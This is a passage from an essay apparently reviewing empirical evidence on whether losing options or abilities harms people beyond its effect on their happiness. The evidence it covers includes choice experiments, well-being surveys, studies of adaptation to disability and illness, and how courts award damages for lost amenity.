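| Painless, can't sing | None, if she never misses it | None | Clear and permanent |
| Painful and can't sing | Large | Same as for a painful full recovery | Clear and permanent |

To establish what a goal-based account predicts, the researchers would first need to ask a separate group what such a woman wants. They could also include a version in which she loves singing. If participants thought the loss of her voice was serious only in that version, they would be judging by her goals or by the unhappiness they expected her to feel. Telling them that she soon took up the piano and was just as happy would help to distinguish these two explanations. If they thought the loss was fairly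 serious even when she had never wanted to sing, they would be agreeing with Sen that an unused ability can matter, unless they thought she might change her mind.

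## Choices and surveys that show what people value for themselves

People who read about a woman losing a singing voice she never wanted can call it a serious loss without giving anything up themselves. Choices in which people must give something up to keep an option are stronger evidence of what they value. If people do this for options they never expect to use, that gives some support to Sen's view that unused freedom can matter. These choices also involve no wrongdoer, so blame can't distort them.

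### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested this with a computer game. A player sees three doors and has 100 clicks. Clicking on a door opens the room behind it but earns nothing. Each further click inside the room pays a random sum, which averages 3 cents in all three rooms but varies more in some than in others. Changing rooms uses up a click, so a player who knew the payoffs would choose one room and stay there.

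Some players could return to any room at any time. For the others, each click shrank the two doors they were not using by a fifteenth of their original width. Clicking on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door the player ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for the rest of the game.

Players with permanent doors changed rooms 7.5 times on average, and players with vanishing doors 16.7 times. The first group earned 8% less than they would have by staying in one room throughout, and the second group earned 14% less. The whole game was worth about $3, so the difference between the groups was less than 20 cents.

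These players didn't know what the rooms paid, so keeping all three available while they found out may have been sensible. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely therefore told some players that all three rooms paid the same on average, and let others practise first. Both groups switched less than players without this information, but the threat of losing a door affected them about as much. In a third experiment, the effect persisted even when each switch cost 3 cents.

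The fourth experiment is the most useful for a theory of harm. The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, so players had a good reason to settle in one of them. Some players could also bring back a vanished door by pressing a button, which cost 0, 6 or 30 cents depending on the group.

| What happens to a neglected door | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| It stays open | 6.1 |
| It vanishes for good | 12.8 |
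| It vanishes, but returning is free | 10.4 |
| It vanishes, and returning costs 6 cents | 13.0 |
| It vanishes, and returning costs 30 cents | 12.1 |

Players who can return to a closed room without penalty can always reach every room with one click, just as if the doors had stayed open. Yet these players switched considerably more often than those whose doors stayed open. Shin and Ariely conclude that people's dislike of seeing an option disappear matters more than any wish for flexibility. If so, players were using up clicks to prevent something that neither an option-based nor a goal-based measure would count as a loss. But only 91 people took part, spread over five groups, so the experiment could easily have missed an additional, moderate wish for flexibility.

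The result suggests that the runner might give a few dollars to save the local painting studio even though she never paints. It doesn't show that she would be worse off if the studio closed, because the number of switches measures what players did to keep a door, not how much they missed it afterwards.

### Paying to decide for oneself

People may also care about who makes a decision, whatever the options are. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) measured how much money this is worth to people, using a game for two players, a principal and an agent. The principal starts with the right to run a project. Whoever runs it chooses between two versions, one better for the principal and the other usually better for the agent, and then decides how much effort to put in. Effort costs money and raises the chance that the project succeeds.

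A principal might keep control only because she expects the agent to be lazy or selfish. To rule out this explanation, Bartling and colleagues asked each principal for the lowest level of effort by the agent at which she would hand over the project. At that level, keeping the project and handing it over should be equally attractive to her, and each option amounts to a lottery with known chances and payoffs. Later, the same principals saw these lotteries again with no mention of the game, and the researchers measured the sure sum of money each lottery was worth to them.

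On average, principals valued the lotteries from handing over the decision 16.7% more than the lotteries from staying in charge. A principal who cared only about results would have valued them equally. For example, a principal whose own plan was worth 100 points to her would hand over the decision only for something worth about 117, so she would give up about 17 points to decide for herself. Most participants put a positive value on deciding. The result held across ten versions of the game, and the value rose with the amount at stake.

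*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes further experiments in France and Japan, which compared three possible motives for valuing control: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. This result counts slightly against explaining the locked room by Raz's idea of independence. However, the laboratory partner took over a project by agreement, and people may care much more about independence when someone takes it by force, as a jailer does.

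These experiments are good evidence that people value control beyond the results it brings. They are weaker evidence for counting options, because a principal who hands over the project loses a decision she would have made, whereas the runner loses a studio she would never have visited. The wish to make one's own decisions could also be one of the goals that a goal-based measure should include, but Bartling and colleagues show how to measure that wish separately, so nobody has to add it to the list of goals after seeing what people mind.

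### Options that leave people less satisfied

Options that people want to keep don't always make them happier. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to print photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. The researchers asked one group of students to predict how much they would prefer the print they kept, and another to report how they felt some days later.

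The students making predictions expected that being able to swap would not affect how much they liked their print. But among those who reported their actual feelings, students whose choice was final came to like their print more, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap. Only one student asked to swap. The difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired.

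Because students might choose more carefully when a choice is final, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second study in which students chose an art poster before learning whether they could exchange it. The result was similar. The researchers then described both versions to a new group, and most people said they would rather be in the one that let them change their minds.

Gilbert and Ebert explain this by saying that people look for faults in things they can still return and for merits in things they can't. For example, the committed owner of a tiny sports car enjoys feeling as if he is in a space capsule, while a buyer who can still return it keeps noticing how cramped it is. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 25 students in the first study and 29 in the second reported their actual feelings, and the statistical results were not especially strong.

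If the explanation is right, a shop that stops accepting returns takes away an option most customers want, but makes some of them happier with their purchases. A simple preference theory implies that these customers have lost something, while a hedonist would say they have gained. Asking people in advance how bad it would be to lose an option may therefore give a very different answer from measuring their satisfaction afterwards. Forecasts about disability raise the same problem.

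The psychologist Barry Schwartz argued in *The Paradox of Choice* that too much choice contributes to bad decisions, anxiety and even clinical depression. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. Shoppers at an upmarket grocery saw a display of either 24 jams or 6. About 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with about 30% at the small one.

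Collins (2014), in *Not the jam study again*, argued for retiring this story or heavily qualifying it in light of later research. Some later experiments found that people do better with more choice, and across many experiments the average effect of having more options is close to zero. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman concluded in 2015 that choice overload is more likely when options are hard to compare and people don't know what they want.

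So an extra option that nobody asked for is not reliably a benefit or a burden. This fits the goal-based measure better than one that counts every additional option as a benefit. But most of these experiments involve consumer goods, such as flavors of jam, so they are a poor guide to how losing a choice of careers affects people.

### Choices that go against expected happiness

Surveys can cover far more of life than laboratory games, and economists have used them to ask whether people want only happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented respondents with pairs of alternatives in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, such as a well-paid job that leaves less time for sleep and a lower-paid job with better hours. Respondents said which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being, as measured by questions about happiness or satisfaction.

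People usually chose the option they expected to make them happier. Among options they expected to make them equally happy, they tended to choose the one they thought would give them more control over their lives. A sense of purpose, their family's happiness and social status also helped explain their choices.

This supports the idea that people care about control for more than the happiness it brings. The results were similar for their family's happiness and a sense of purpose, so the finding isn't specific to control. People's choices also usually matched what they expected would make them happier, so expected happiness remains a good guide to most of these choices.

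In a 2014 study, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues then asked people to choose between bundles of improvements in different aspects of life. People placed a high value on happiness and life satisfaction, but also on aspects related to family, health, security, moral values and freedoms, including freedom of choice and the resources to make use of it. If people cared about options only because options make them happier, freedom of choice and resources should have added little once happiness was on the list. But the comparisons were rather rough, because the researchers described changes in words such as "slightly more" and didn't ask how much of each aspect respondents already had.

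### Comparing 126 aspects of life

A newer survey deals with both problems. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask respondents to rate aspects of their lives over the past year from 0 to 100, then to choose between small changes from those ratings. For instance, a respondent might choose between raising her family's happiness from 70 to 72 and raising how much people honor her culture and traditions from 50 to 56. Some choices are between two improvements and others between two losses. Each change is between 1 and 8 points, chosen at random.

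If she chooses the 2 points of family happiness over the 6 points of honor, each point of family happiness is presumably worth more than three times as much to her. More generally, let *M* be the value of one extra point of an aspect, which economists call its marginal utility, and let Δ be the size of the change on offer. A respondent who never made mistakes would choose aspect A over aspect B whenever

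*M*<sub>A</sub> × Δ<sub>A</sub> > *M*<sub>B</sub> × Δ<sub>B</sub>.

Real respondents are less consistent, so the model gives a probability of choosing A:

Φ[(ln *M*<sub>A</sub> − ln *M*<sub>B</sub> + ln(Δ<sub>A</sub>/Δ<sub>B</sub>)) / σ].

Here ln is the natural logarithm, σ measures how erratic the respondent's choices are, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose a point of A is worth twice as much to a respondent as a point of B. If she is offered 2 points of A or 4 of B, she chooses A half the time. If she is offered 4 points of either and σ is 1, she chooses A with probability Φ(ln 2), or about 76%.

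The estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They were not a representative sample. In the paper's May 2025 version, a point of "Your children's health" was worth about 67 times as much among parents as a point of the average aspect. Life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and status came near the bottom. Benjamin and colleagues have since revised the paper and summarize the priorities as family, money and health, not necessarily in that order.

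The *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists two aspects that bear directly on ability: "Your sense of control over your life" and having "many options and possibilities in your life and the freedom to choose among them". Neither is in the top ten of the 126 aspects, and all ten involve family or other loved ones. In a ranking that Benjamin and colleagues presented at an economics conference, the ninth was "Your ability to protect your loved ones", which is an ability, but one that people want for a particular purpose.

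Money and health come closer to options in general, because they are useful for almost any goal. They resemble the $100 in Turner's example and Feinberg's welfare interests. The revised paper also places financial freedom and financial security among the most valued aspects. So people seem to give a lot of weight to some all-purpose means, but they don't weight every opportunity equally, whereas the simple option-based measure does.

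However, the ranking shows what people would like a little more of, given what they already have. Someone with plenty of water will pay almost nothing for another glass, but would pay a great deal not to die of thirst. Americans who already feel free may likewise give up little for another point of freedom, and their answers can't show how bad prison would be.

People can also have a sense of control without having control. The man in the locked room feels fully in control all evening because he never learns that he can't leave. The aspect about options is closer to what an option-based measure tracks, but respondents can rate only the options they know about.

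The survey is also a poor test of how much people care about strangers. For public matters, such as trust in the nation's courts, respondents are asked to consider only themselves and their loved ones. They imagine moving to one of two planets, knowing that their choice won't affect the lives of the other inhabitants of either planet. Public matters ranked low, but people following these instructions would leave out most of what an altruist cares about, so their answers don't show whether news of torture on a distant planet would matter to them.

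### When a loved one falls ill

The survey's evidence about family is more helpful. The woman whose brother falls gravely ill loses little on an option-based measure but a lot on a goal-based one. Respondents' choices clearly favor the goal-based answer. The conference ranking puts children's health first, a partner's health second, and the health of parents and siblings third.

Parents seem to value their children's health for more than its effect on their own feelings. Respondents could choose an increase in their own happiness directly, and they valued a point of that much less than a point of their children's health. They were also told to assume that every other aspect of their life stayed the same, so parents who followed this instruction were choosing their children's health with their own happiness held fixed. If parents wanted healthy children only to avoid being miserable themselves,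 their choices would instead be further evidence that people value feelings.

Few parents can imagine a sick child while holding their own happiness fixed, so some concern for their own feelings probably remains in these answers. Respondents could object that two aspects "go hand in hand", but they didn't have to. Some may also have given the answer that sounded best, since few parents want to be seen putting anything above their child's health. In the May 2025 version, a measure of this social pressure explained about 15% of the variation in the values, but adjusting for it left the ranking largely unchanged.

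The figure of 67 needs more caution than the ranking. No question offered a ratio above 8 to 1, so no parent directly chose 1 point of a child's health over 60 points of something else. The figure comes from a model that combines many smaller comparisons. Taken literally, it implies that a 2-point fall in a child's health is worse for a parent than completely losing an average aspect of life, since 2 × 67 is more than 100. The questions were about small changes, so they can't support that conclusion.

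A measure of everyone's options will count the sick brother's illness, because he loses options himself, and for many purposes that may be enough. But the total would be the same whether he had a devoted family or nobody. The measure includes his sister's loss only if it covers what she wants for other people.

It is less clear that a child's illness *harms* the parent. The survey shows what people would choose, and a parent may choose a child's health purely for the child's sake. Feinberg would call the illness a setback to the parent's own interests, but a hedonist would count only the parent's distress as harm to her. Turner set out to explain what matters to people, and the choices show that such an account has to include more than their own options.

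### Whether people would settle for feeling good

Nozick devised the experience machine thought experiment to show that people want more than pleasant feelings. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of students who read a version close to Nozick's said they would not plug in. This is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears, because people may refuse because they distrust machines or are attached to the lives they already have.

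Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along by mistake, and to choose whether to stay in it or return to their real lives. He told some students nothing definite about the life outside, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really rich artists living in Monaco.

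| Real life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Not described | 46% |
| Prisoner | 87% |
| Rich artist in Monaco | 50% |

Half of the students stayed even when they could have left for Monaco. Nearly everyone should have left in that case if people cared only about their real options, and in every case if they cared only about contact with reality. De Brigard argues that people prefer whatever life they are used to, whether or not it is real. His students may also have been reluctant to lose the people and projects they knew, even after learning that these were simulated.

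Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking students to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine. The students split almost evenly between the machine and reality, so the usual refusal to plug in is weaker evidence for the value of reality than Nozick thought. But the result doesn't vindicate hedonism either, since about half the students still chose reality for someone who would never notice the difference.

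In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with pills. More people would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than would plug into the machine, so some of the resistance is to the machine itself. Far more would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. People who choose that pill may expect to enjoy its effects, but they would evidently rather be able to do more in the real world than merely feel good.

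## What people report after losing abilities

Few of the people who turn down an experience machine have lost a major ability, so they can only guess how much they would miss one. People with a lasting disability can answer from experience. Their reports also help separate feelings from options, because their happiness may recover, which psychologists call adaptation, while their options stay reduced.

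### How far happiness recovers

The most useful evidence comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year, including some both before and after they become disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a British panel whose members rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7, and studied those who described themselves as too sick or disabled to work. Among the 61 with at least five consecutive years of ratings, average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability began. It fell to 3.7 in the year of onset and recovered to 4.1 two years later. In a much smaller group disabled by accidents, satisfaction dropped by nearly two points and recovered slightly more than half of that.

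Oswald and Powdthavee then estimated the effect of disability while holding income and other circumstances constant. They counted a disability as severe if the person couldn't manage at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs or getting dressed.

| | Effect on satisfaction at onset | Effect after three years | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate disability | −0.41 | −0.20 | About 50% |
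| Severe disability | −0.60 | −0.41 | About 30% |

The psychologist Richard Lucas analyzed the same British panel and a German one, and concluded in 2007 that people hardly adapt to disability. According to The Incidental Economist's *Adaptation to disability*, he followed the Germans for an average of about seven years on either side of onset, and his result held after he adjusted for changes in income and employment.

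Oswald and Powdthavee aren't certain why their results differ from Lucas's, but they suspect the statistical method. The figures in the table compare each person with themselves in other years. When they used a method that also compares different people, the adaptation disappeared, and they think Lucas's method is closer to that one. Comparing people only with themselves seems better here because those who became disabled were less satisfied than average beforehand, and comparing different people can make that difference look like a lasting effect of disability.

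Neither analysis supports the popular belief that people who become severely disabled are soon as happy as they were before. A man who loses the use of his legs may later report being as happy as before, but this is not typical, and a hedonist can agree that much of the harm to many people in his position is permanent.

Many people nevertheless live well with a disability. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox* (1999), and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The paradox is that most outsiders would think such lives undesirable. But nearly half of this group did not describe their lives this way, and those who did may have had better lives before their disability.

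### Dialysis patients' moods during the day

Answers to a general question about one's life may depend on what the person remembers or wants to believe. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, avoided this problem by sampling moods as they happened. The patients had kidney failure, and a machine filtered their blood three times a week for about three hours at a time. For a week, 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education carried a pocket computer that beeped at random moments, usually once every 90 minutes. At each beep they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their average mood in various real and imagined situations.

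| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured mood | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood that week, as recalled afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined mood on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined mood if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The healthy people expected dialysis to make them unhappy on average, but the patients' average mood was positive and only slightly below that of the healthy group. The difference of 0.13 could be due to chance or could be real, since a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but many of the others filled in a short questionnaire and reported much the same mood.

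The patients also overestimated how happy they would have been if they had never been ill. They believed they would have averaged 1.16, well above what healthy people actually experience. So they thought the disease had made them much less happy, although the comparison with healthy people suggests it had lowered their happiness only a little.

Dialysis is a milder test of adaptation than paralysis because most patients can still work, exercise and travel about, though they have to follow a strict diet and spend many hours in treatment. The study also has no record of patients' moods before they fell ill. The study is strong evidence that healthy people misjudge life on dialysis, but weaker evidence about how far people adapt to permanently losing an ability.

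### Why healthy people expect worse

When people imagine an illness, they may focus on what it would take away and overlook what would stay the same. They may also picture the terrible first weeks instead of the years that follow. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) found both arguments in *Whom should we ask?*, their review of 82 articles about whether patients or the general public should judge how bad a condition is.

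*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes an exercise that partly corrects the mistake. Participants thought about good and bad events in their own past and asked themselves whether their feelings had faded more than they would have predicted. Afterwards they rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly.

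People who have recently become disabled tend to overestimate how well they will adapt, so people don't always underestimate their ability to adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found that recently disabled people expected to improve significantly but reported little improvement. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, patients with spinal cord injuries expected their ratings of their own health to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews, but the ratings rose by only 0.06.

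Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues tested whether patients only use the rating scale differently. Someone who has spent months in hospital, for example, might call an ordinary afternoon "very pleasant". They asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If the patients had become more generous with high ratings, they should have rated these circumstances higher too, but they didn't. The patients also ranked their own condition as less severe relative to the others than healthy people did, which more generous ratings can't explain.

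Patients also don't seem to be exaggerating their satisfaction for their doctors. In a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease, half were told the call came from their clinic and half that it came from university researchers interested in local people's life satisfaction. Both groups reported the same satisfaction on average. How people use the rating scale still matters somewhat. *It must be awful for them* reports that raters' own health influences how they distinguish between milder and more severe conditions.

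The possibility that bears most directly on Turner's claim is that patients change what they do and what they want. Helgesson and colleagues found several versions of this in the articles they reviewed, and the versions have different implications for a measure of harm:

- **Better skills.** A man who becomes expert with a wheelchair regains some of what he could do before, so his loss shrinks on both the option-based and the goal-based measure.
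- **New activities.** A cyclist takes up wheelchair racing. Fewer sports are open to him, but if what he wanted was exercise and competition, he has lost little even by the goals he had before the accident.
- **New goals.** He loses interest in sport and goes into local politics. As with the athlete who found other things to care about, the size of his loss depends on which goals one uses.
- **Lower hopes.** He may simply stop wanting whatever he can't have. By his present goals he has lost nothing, but only because he has given up.

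His satisfaction might recover equally well in each case. The last case is a serious problem for any measure based on present goals, because under such a measure, persuading the victim to expect less can undo the harm. Using the goals he had on the day of the accident avoids this, but treats a man who has happily moved on as if he still longed to cycle. A measure based on the options open to him avoids both problems.

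### What patients would give up to be well

Even patients in good spirits may badly want their health back. Researchers measure this with a time trade-off, in which they ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to spend the rest in good health. Loewenstein and Ubel describe its use with people who have a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen that lets waste pass into a bag. The patients imagined having ten years to live. The median patient would give up 18 months of that time to have normal bowel function, although the patients' moods were similar to other people's. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

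Loewenstein and Ubel say this is partly because people care about their range of opportunities, even if they can adapt emotionally to a narrow one. *Pain and suffering awards* applies the same idea to compensation for injuries. If Loewenstein and Ubel are right, patients agree with Sen that ability matters apart from the happiness it brings.

However, patients might also give up months of life for a cure because they expect it to bring happiness that it wouldn't. The dialysis patients in the study by Riis and colleagues believed that they would have been much happier without kidney disease, which would give them a reason to make that trade even if they cared only about happiness. Patients might also want to be rid of a colostomy bag because it can leak, rather than because they want more options.

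There is some evidence that mistaken forecasts aren't the whole explanation. Researchers gave the exercise about past events to people who then valued one of four conditions: paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. The exercise had led people to expect a better life with a disability, but it didn't significantly change how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid the condition. This favors the view that people want the ability itself, although the participants were imagining these conditions and may not have lived with them.

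Loewenstein and Ubel also describe an experiment in which participants read about patients who died at 70 after 30 days in intensive care. Participants said how much earlier a patient could die and still have had an equally good life overall if those last days went better. Three-quarters would shorten a healthy life for at least one improvement. The improvements were less pain, more control over daily surroundings, a say in treatment and support for the family, and the median time given up for each was more than seven months. Someone who judged a life by adding up feelings moment by moment would be unlikely to give up seven months of healthy life to improve 30 days in intensive care.

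The similar figures for pain and control are weak evidence that people value control over their surroundings as much as relief from pain. All four improvements together were worth only 8.3 months, barely more than any one of them, so the participants may have been expressing a general wish for a good death without weighing each improvement separately.

### People who have recovered

People who used to have a colostomy seem to be ideal judges of its harm, since they have lived both with and without one. *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006) reports a survey of 567 members of the public and 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had their colostomy reversed. Jeong and Cairns (2016) list the resulting values in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, on a scale where a year in full health counts as 1.

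| | Value of a year with a colostomy | Share of remaining life they would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 16% |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 36% |
| General public | 0.63 | 37% |

Former colostomy patients gave almost the same answer as people who had never had a colostomy. The researchers suspect that the former patients relied on a theory of how the colostomy must have affected them rather than on accurate memories.

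These differences matter in practice because health services use such values to decide which treatments to pay for. A treatment that gave someone ten years of normal bowel function would be worth (1 − 0.84) × 10 = 1.6 years of full health by the current patients' values, but 3.7 years by the public's. Helgesson and colleagues note that the agency that advises the health service in England and Wales recommends using the public's values, while its Swedish counterpart prefers those of people who have the condition.

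Besides faulty memory, another possible reason former patients give such low values is that their colostomies were reversible. People may find it harder to adapt to a reversible colostomy than to a permanent one.

In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients for six months after colostomies or similar operations. The operations were reversible for 41 patients and permanent for 30. The patients rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7 and placed themselves on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

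| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |

The patients who could hope to recover had better prospects by any measure of ability, yet they ended up less satisfied than those who could not. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off coming to terms with a loss while they still expect to reverse it, and that the possibility of something better makes the present look worse. Gilbert and Ebert's students, who liked their photographs less when they could still swap them, may have been in a similar but milder situation.

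These findings warrant caution because only 33 patients provided usable ratings at both the start and the end, 14 of them with reversible colostomies. The researchers left out the later ratings of 13 others in the reversible group, whose operations had already been reversed by the six-month survey. Those who remained may have included people whose recovery had gone badly or whose second operation was late, which might have disappointed them.

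If the finding is correct, a doctor could raise some patients' satisfaction by making a reversible colostomy permanent. Yet Smith and colleagues themselves point out that almost no one would willingly choose a permanent disability over a temporary one. A measure based only on later satisfaction would therefore rank these outcomes in an order that the patients would reject.

### A model of momentary happiness

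One possible reason why people's feelings don't always match their abilities is that feelings respond to surprises. Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested this in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014). Participants repeatedly chose between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble, and after every few choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their recent expectations, combined with how far the results differed from them, explained these ratings, while their total winnings did not. The researchers first studied 26 people in a laboratory and then found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

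Their equation for happiness after choice *t* is

happiness(*t*) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> Σ γ<sup>*t*−*j*</sup> *CR*<sub>*j*</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> Σ γ<sup>*t*−*j*</sup> *EV*<sub>*j*</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub> Σ γ<sup>*t*−*j*</sup> *RPE*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where each sum runs over all choices *j* up to and including *t*. *CR* is the certain reward, if the person took it. If they gambled, *EV* is the gamble's average payoff and *RPE*, the reward prediction error, is the actual payoff minus that average. The weights *w* differ from person to person, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older events count for less.

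Suppose a player's usual happiness *w*<sub>0</sub> is 50, with *w*<sub>2</sub> = 2, *w*<sub>3</sub> = 6 and γ = 0.5. She takes a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing, so *EV* is £1. If she wins, the prediction error is +1 and her happiness is 50 + 2 + 6 = 58. If she loses, it is 50 + 2 − 6 = 46. The effect then halves with each round. After a win, her happiness would drop from 58 to 54 and then to 52 if nothing else happened, even though she would still have the £2.

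The example can also cover a lasting loss. Suppose she has come to expect £1 a round and always gets it. Each round's expected value counts half as much as the next round's, so together they add up to 2 and her happiness settles at 50 + 2 × 2 = 54. Then a round unexpectedly pays only 50p, and her happiness falls by 6 × 0.5 = 3 points to 51. If every later round pays 50p and she comes to expect that, the disappointment fades and her happiness settles at 50 + 2 × 1 = 52. She has then recovered a third of the drop in her happiness, even though her income has halved for good.

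With these invented weights, the model produces partial adaptation like that which Oswald and Powdthavee found. This doesn't prove anything about disability, because Rutledge and colleagues studied small sums of money over a few minutes. But the model shows how someone's feelings could partly recover while their prospects stayed just as low.

The model fits Turner's idea that people feel impact when they revise their beliefs about their prospects. A patient who learns that he won't walk again revises those beliefs all at once, and years later he has little left to revise. If this is right, his distress when he hears the news may be a better measure of the size of the loss than his satisfaction ten years later. But his distress also depends on his expectations, and the healthy people who imagined dialysis expected far too much misery.

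### Social causes of lost opportunity

Disability scholars object to attributing all of these lost opportunities to the body. In 1976 a British campaign group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, distinguished impairment, such as lacking a limb, from disability, which it defined as the exclusion that society adds. A woman who uses a wheelchair can't take a job on the third floor of a building with no lift. If the owner installs one, she can take the job even though her impairment hasn't changed.

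Everyone whom Oswald and Powdthavee counted as disabled in their panel study was out of work, and some of them might have been able to work for a more accommodating employer. Part of the lasting drop in satisfaction may therefore come from workplaces rather than the impairments themselves.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that being disabled is a way of differing from most people and doesn't by itself make someone worse off, although it can be bad for particular people or in particular circumstances. She can still condemn disabling someone without their consent, because becoming disabled is usually a hard change even if the life that follows is just as good. According to Swedloff and Huang's *Tort Damages and the New Science of Happiness* (2010), the legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger make a related argument that court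 awards for lost enjoyment of life encourage people with disabilities to see their lives as tragedies.

The size of a loss can't be judged from the injury alone, because it also depends on the person's surroundings. The same spinal injury removes far more options in a town full of steps than in one with ramps. This is compatible with measuring options, and Sen's notion of capability already includes the effects of surroundings. Some losses, such as those due to pain or exhaustion, would remain in any town, so better arrangements can reduce the harm without always removing it.

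### Asking people what they are able to do

Health researchers use questionnaires to measure capability directly. One of the best known is the ICECAP-A, which Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published in 2012. It covers five areas of an adult's life: feeling settled and secure; love, friendship and support; independence; achievement and progress; and enjoyment and pleasure. For each area, people choose one of four statements about how much they can have or do. Researchers combine the answers into a score from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability), using weights based on the British public's judgments.

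The questions cover what people can do in their actual circumstances, so a new lift at work could improve someone's score. In principle, researchers could follow people through an illness and see whether their capability stays low after their happiness has recovered.

In practice the two overlap, because enjoyment is one of the five areas and a drop in happiness can lower the capability score directly. In 2015 Paul Mitchell and colleagues compared people with seven health conditions in six countries, and those with depression had the lowest average capability. Depression takes away abilities, since someone who can't concentrate or get out of bed can do very little. It also makes people pessimistic about what they could do if they tried, and the questionnaire can't separate these effects.

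Adaptation can also distort the answers. A former cyclist who now cares only about local politics may truthfully say that he can make progress in every part of his life. His score could then return to its old level even though his legs have not recovered. To find out whether his options have returned, researchers would have to ask about specific activities, including those he has given up, and ask separately how much he minds any he can no longer do.

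## What courts and jurors count as a loss

Researchers can ask the former cyclist how much he minds what he can no longer do. If a careless driver injured him, a court may also have to decide how much money he should receive for that loss. Judges and jurors have done this for centuries, in real cases and after hearing both sides, and judges usually publish their reasons. Their decisions are a record of careful judgments about what people lose when someone injures them or locks them up.

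The legal record is an imperfect guide to what ordinary people think. Judges are a small and unusual group, they have to follow earlier decisions that they may dislike, and they consider more than the size of the loss. For example, death takes away every option a person has, yet for decades English courts awarded a dead person's estate only a small standard sum for the lost years of life, and Parliament abolished even that in 1982. (Relatives can claim for some of their own losses.) People complained that this made it cheaper to kill a man than to maim him. In *West (H.) & Son Ltd v Shephard* (1963), Lord Reid replied in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that damages are meant to compensate the injured person, and nobody can compensate the dead. A low award therefore doesn't show that judges thought the loss was small, and the reasons they give are often better evidence of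 their views than the amounts they award.

### What an award pays for

Part of an award replaces money, such as the cost of care and lost pay. Some courts estimate what the victim would have earned, while many American courts compensate for lost earning capacity, meaning what the victim could have earned. Suppose a driver injures the hand of a surgeon who has left medicine for good to run a small bookshop. She may lose no income she would have earned, but she can no longer return to surgery. Estimating what she would have earned follows the counterfactual account of harm, while compensating for lost earning capacity is closer to counting options.

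The rest of the award is for losses that have no price. The Law Commission's *Damages for Personal Injury* (1995), a consultation paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists pain and suffering separately from loss of amenity, which is the loss of the ability to do and enjoy the ordinary things of life. A broken leg hurts, but if it heals completely, the victim loses little amenity after the first few months. Many American courts use the term "loss of enjoyment of life", and lawyers also speak of hedonic damages. According to Bagenstos and Schlanger's *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (2007), these damages cover limits on a person's ability to take part in and enjoy normal activities, and to pursue talents and hobbies.

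So courts treat suffering and lost ability as separate losses and award damages for both. This is evidence against any theory in which only one of them is a harm, but it doesn't show how much weight each should have.

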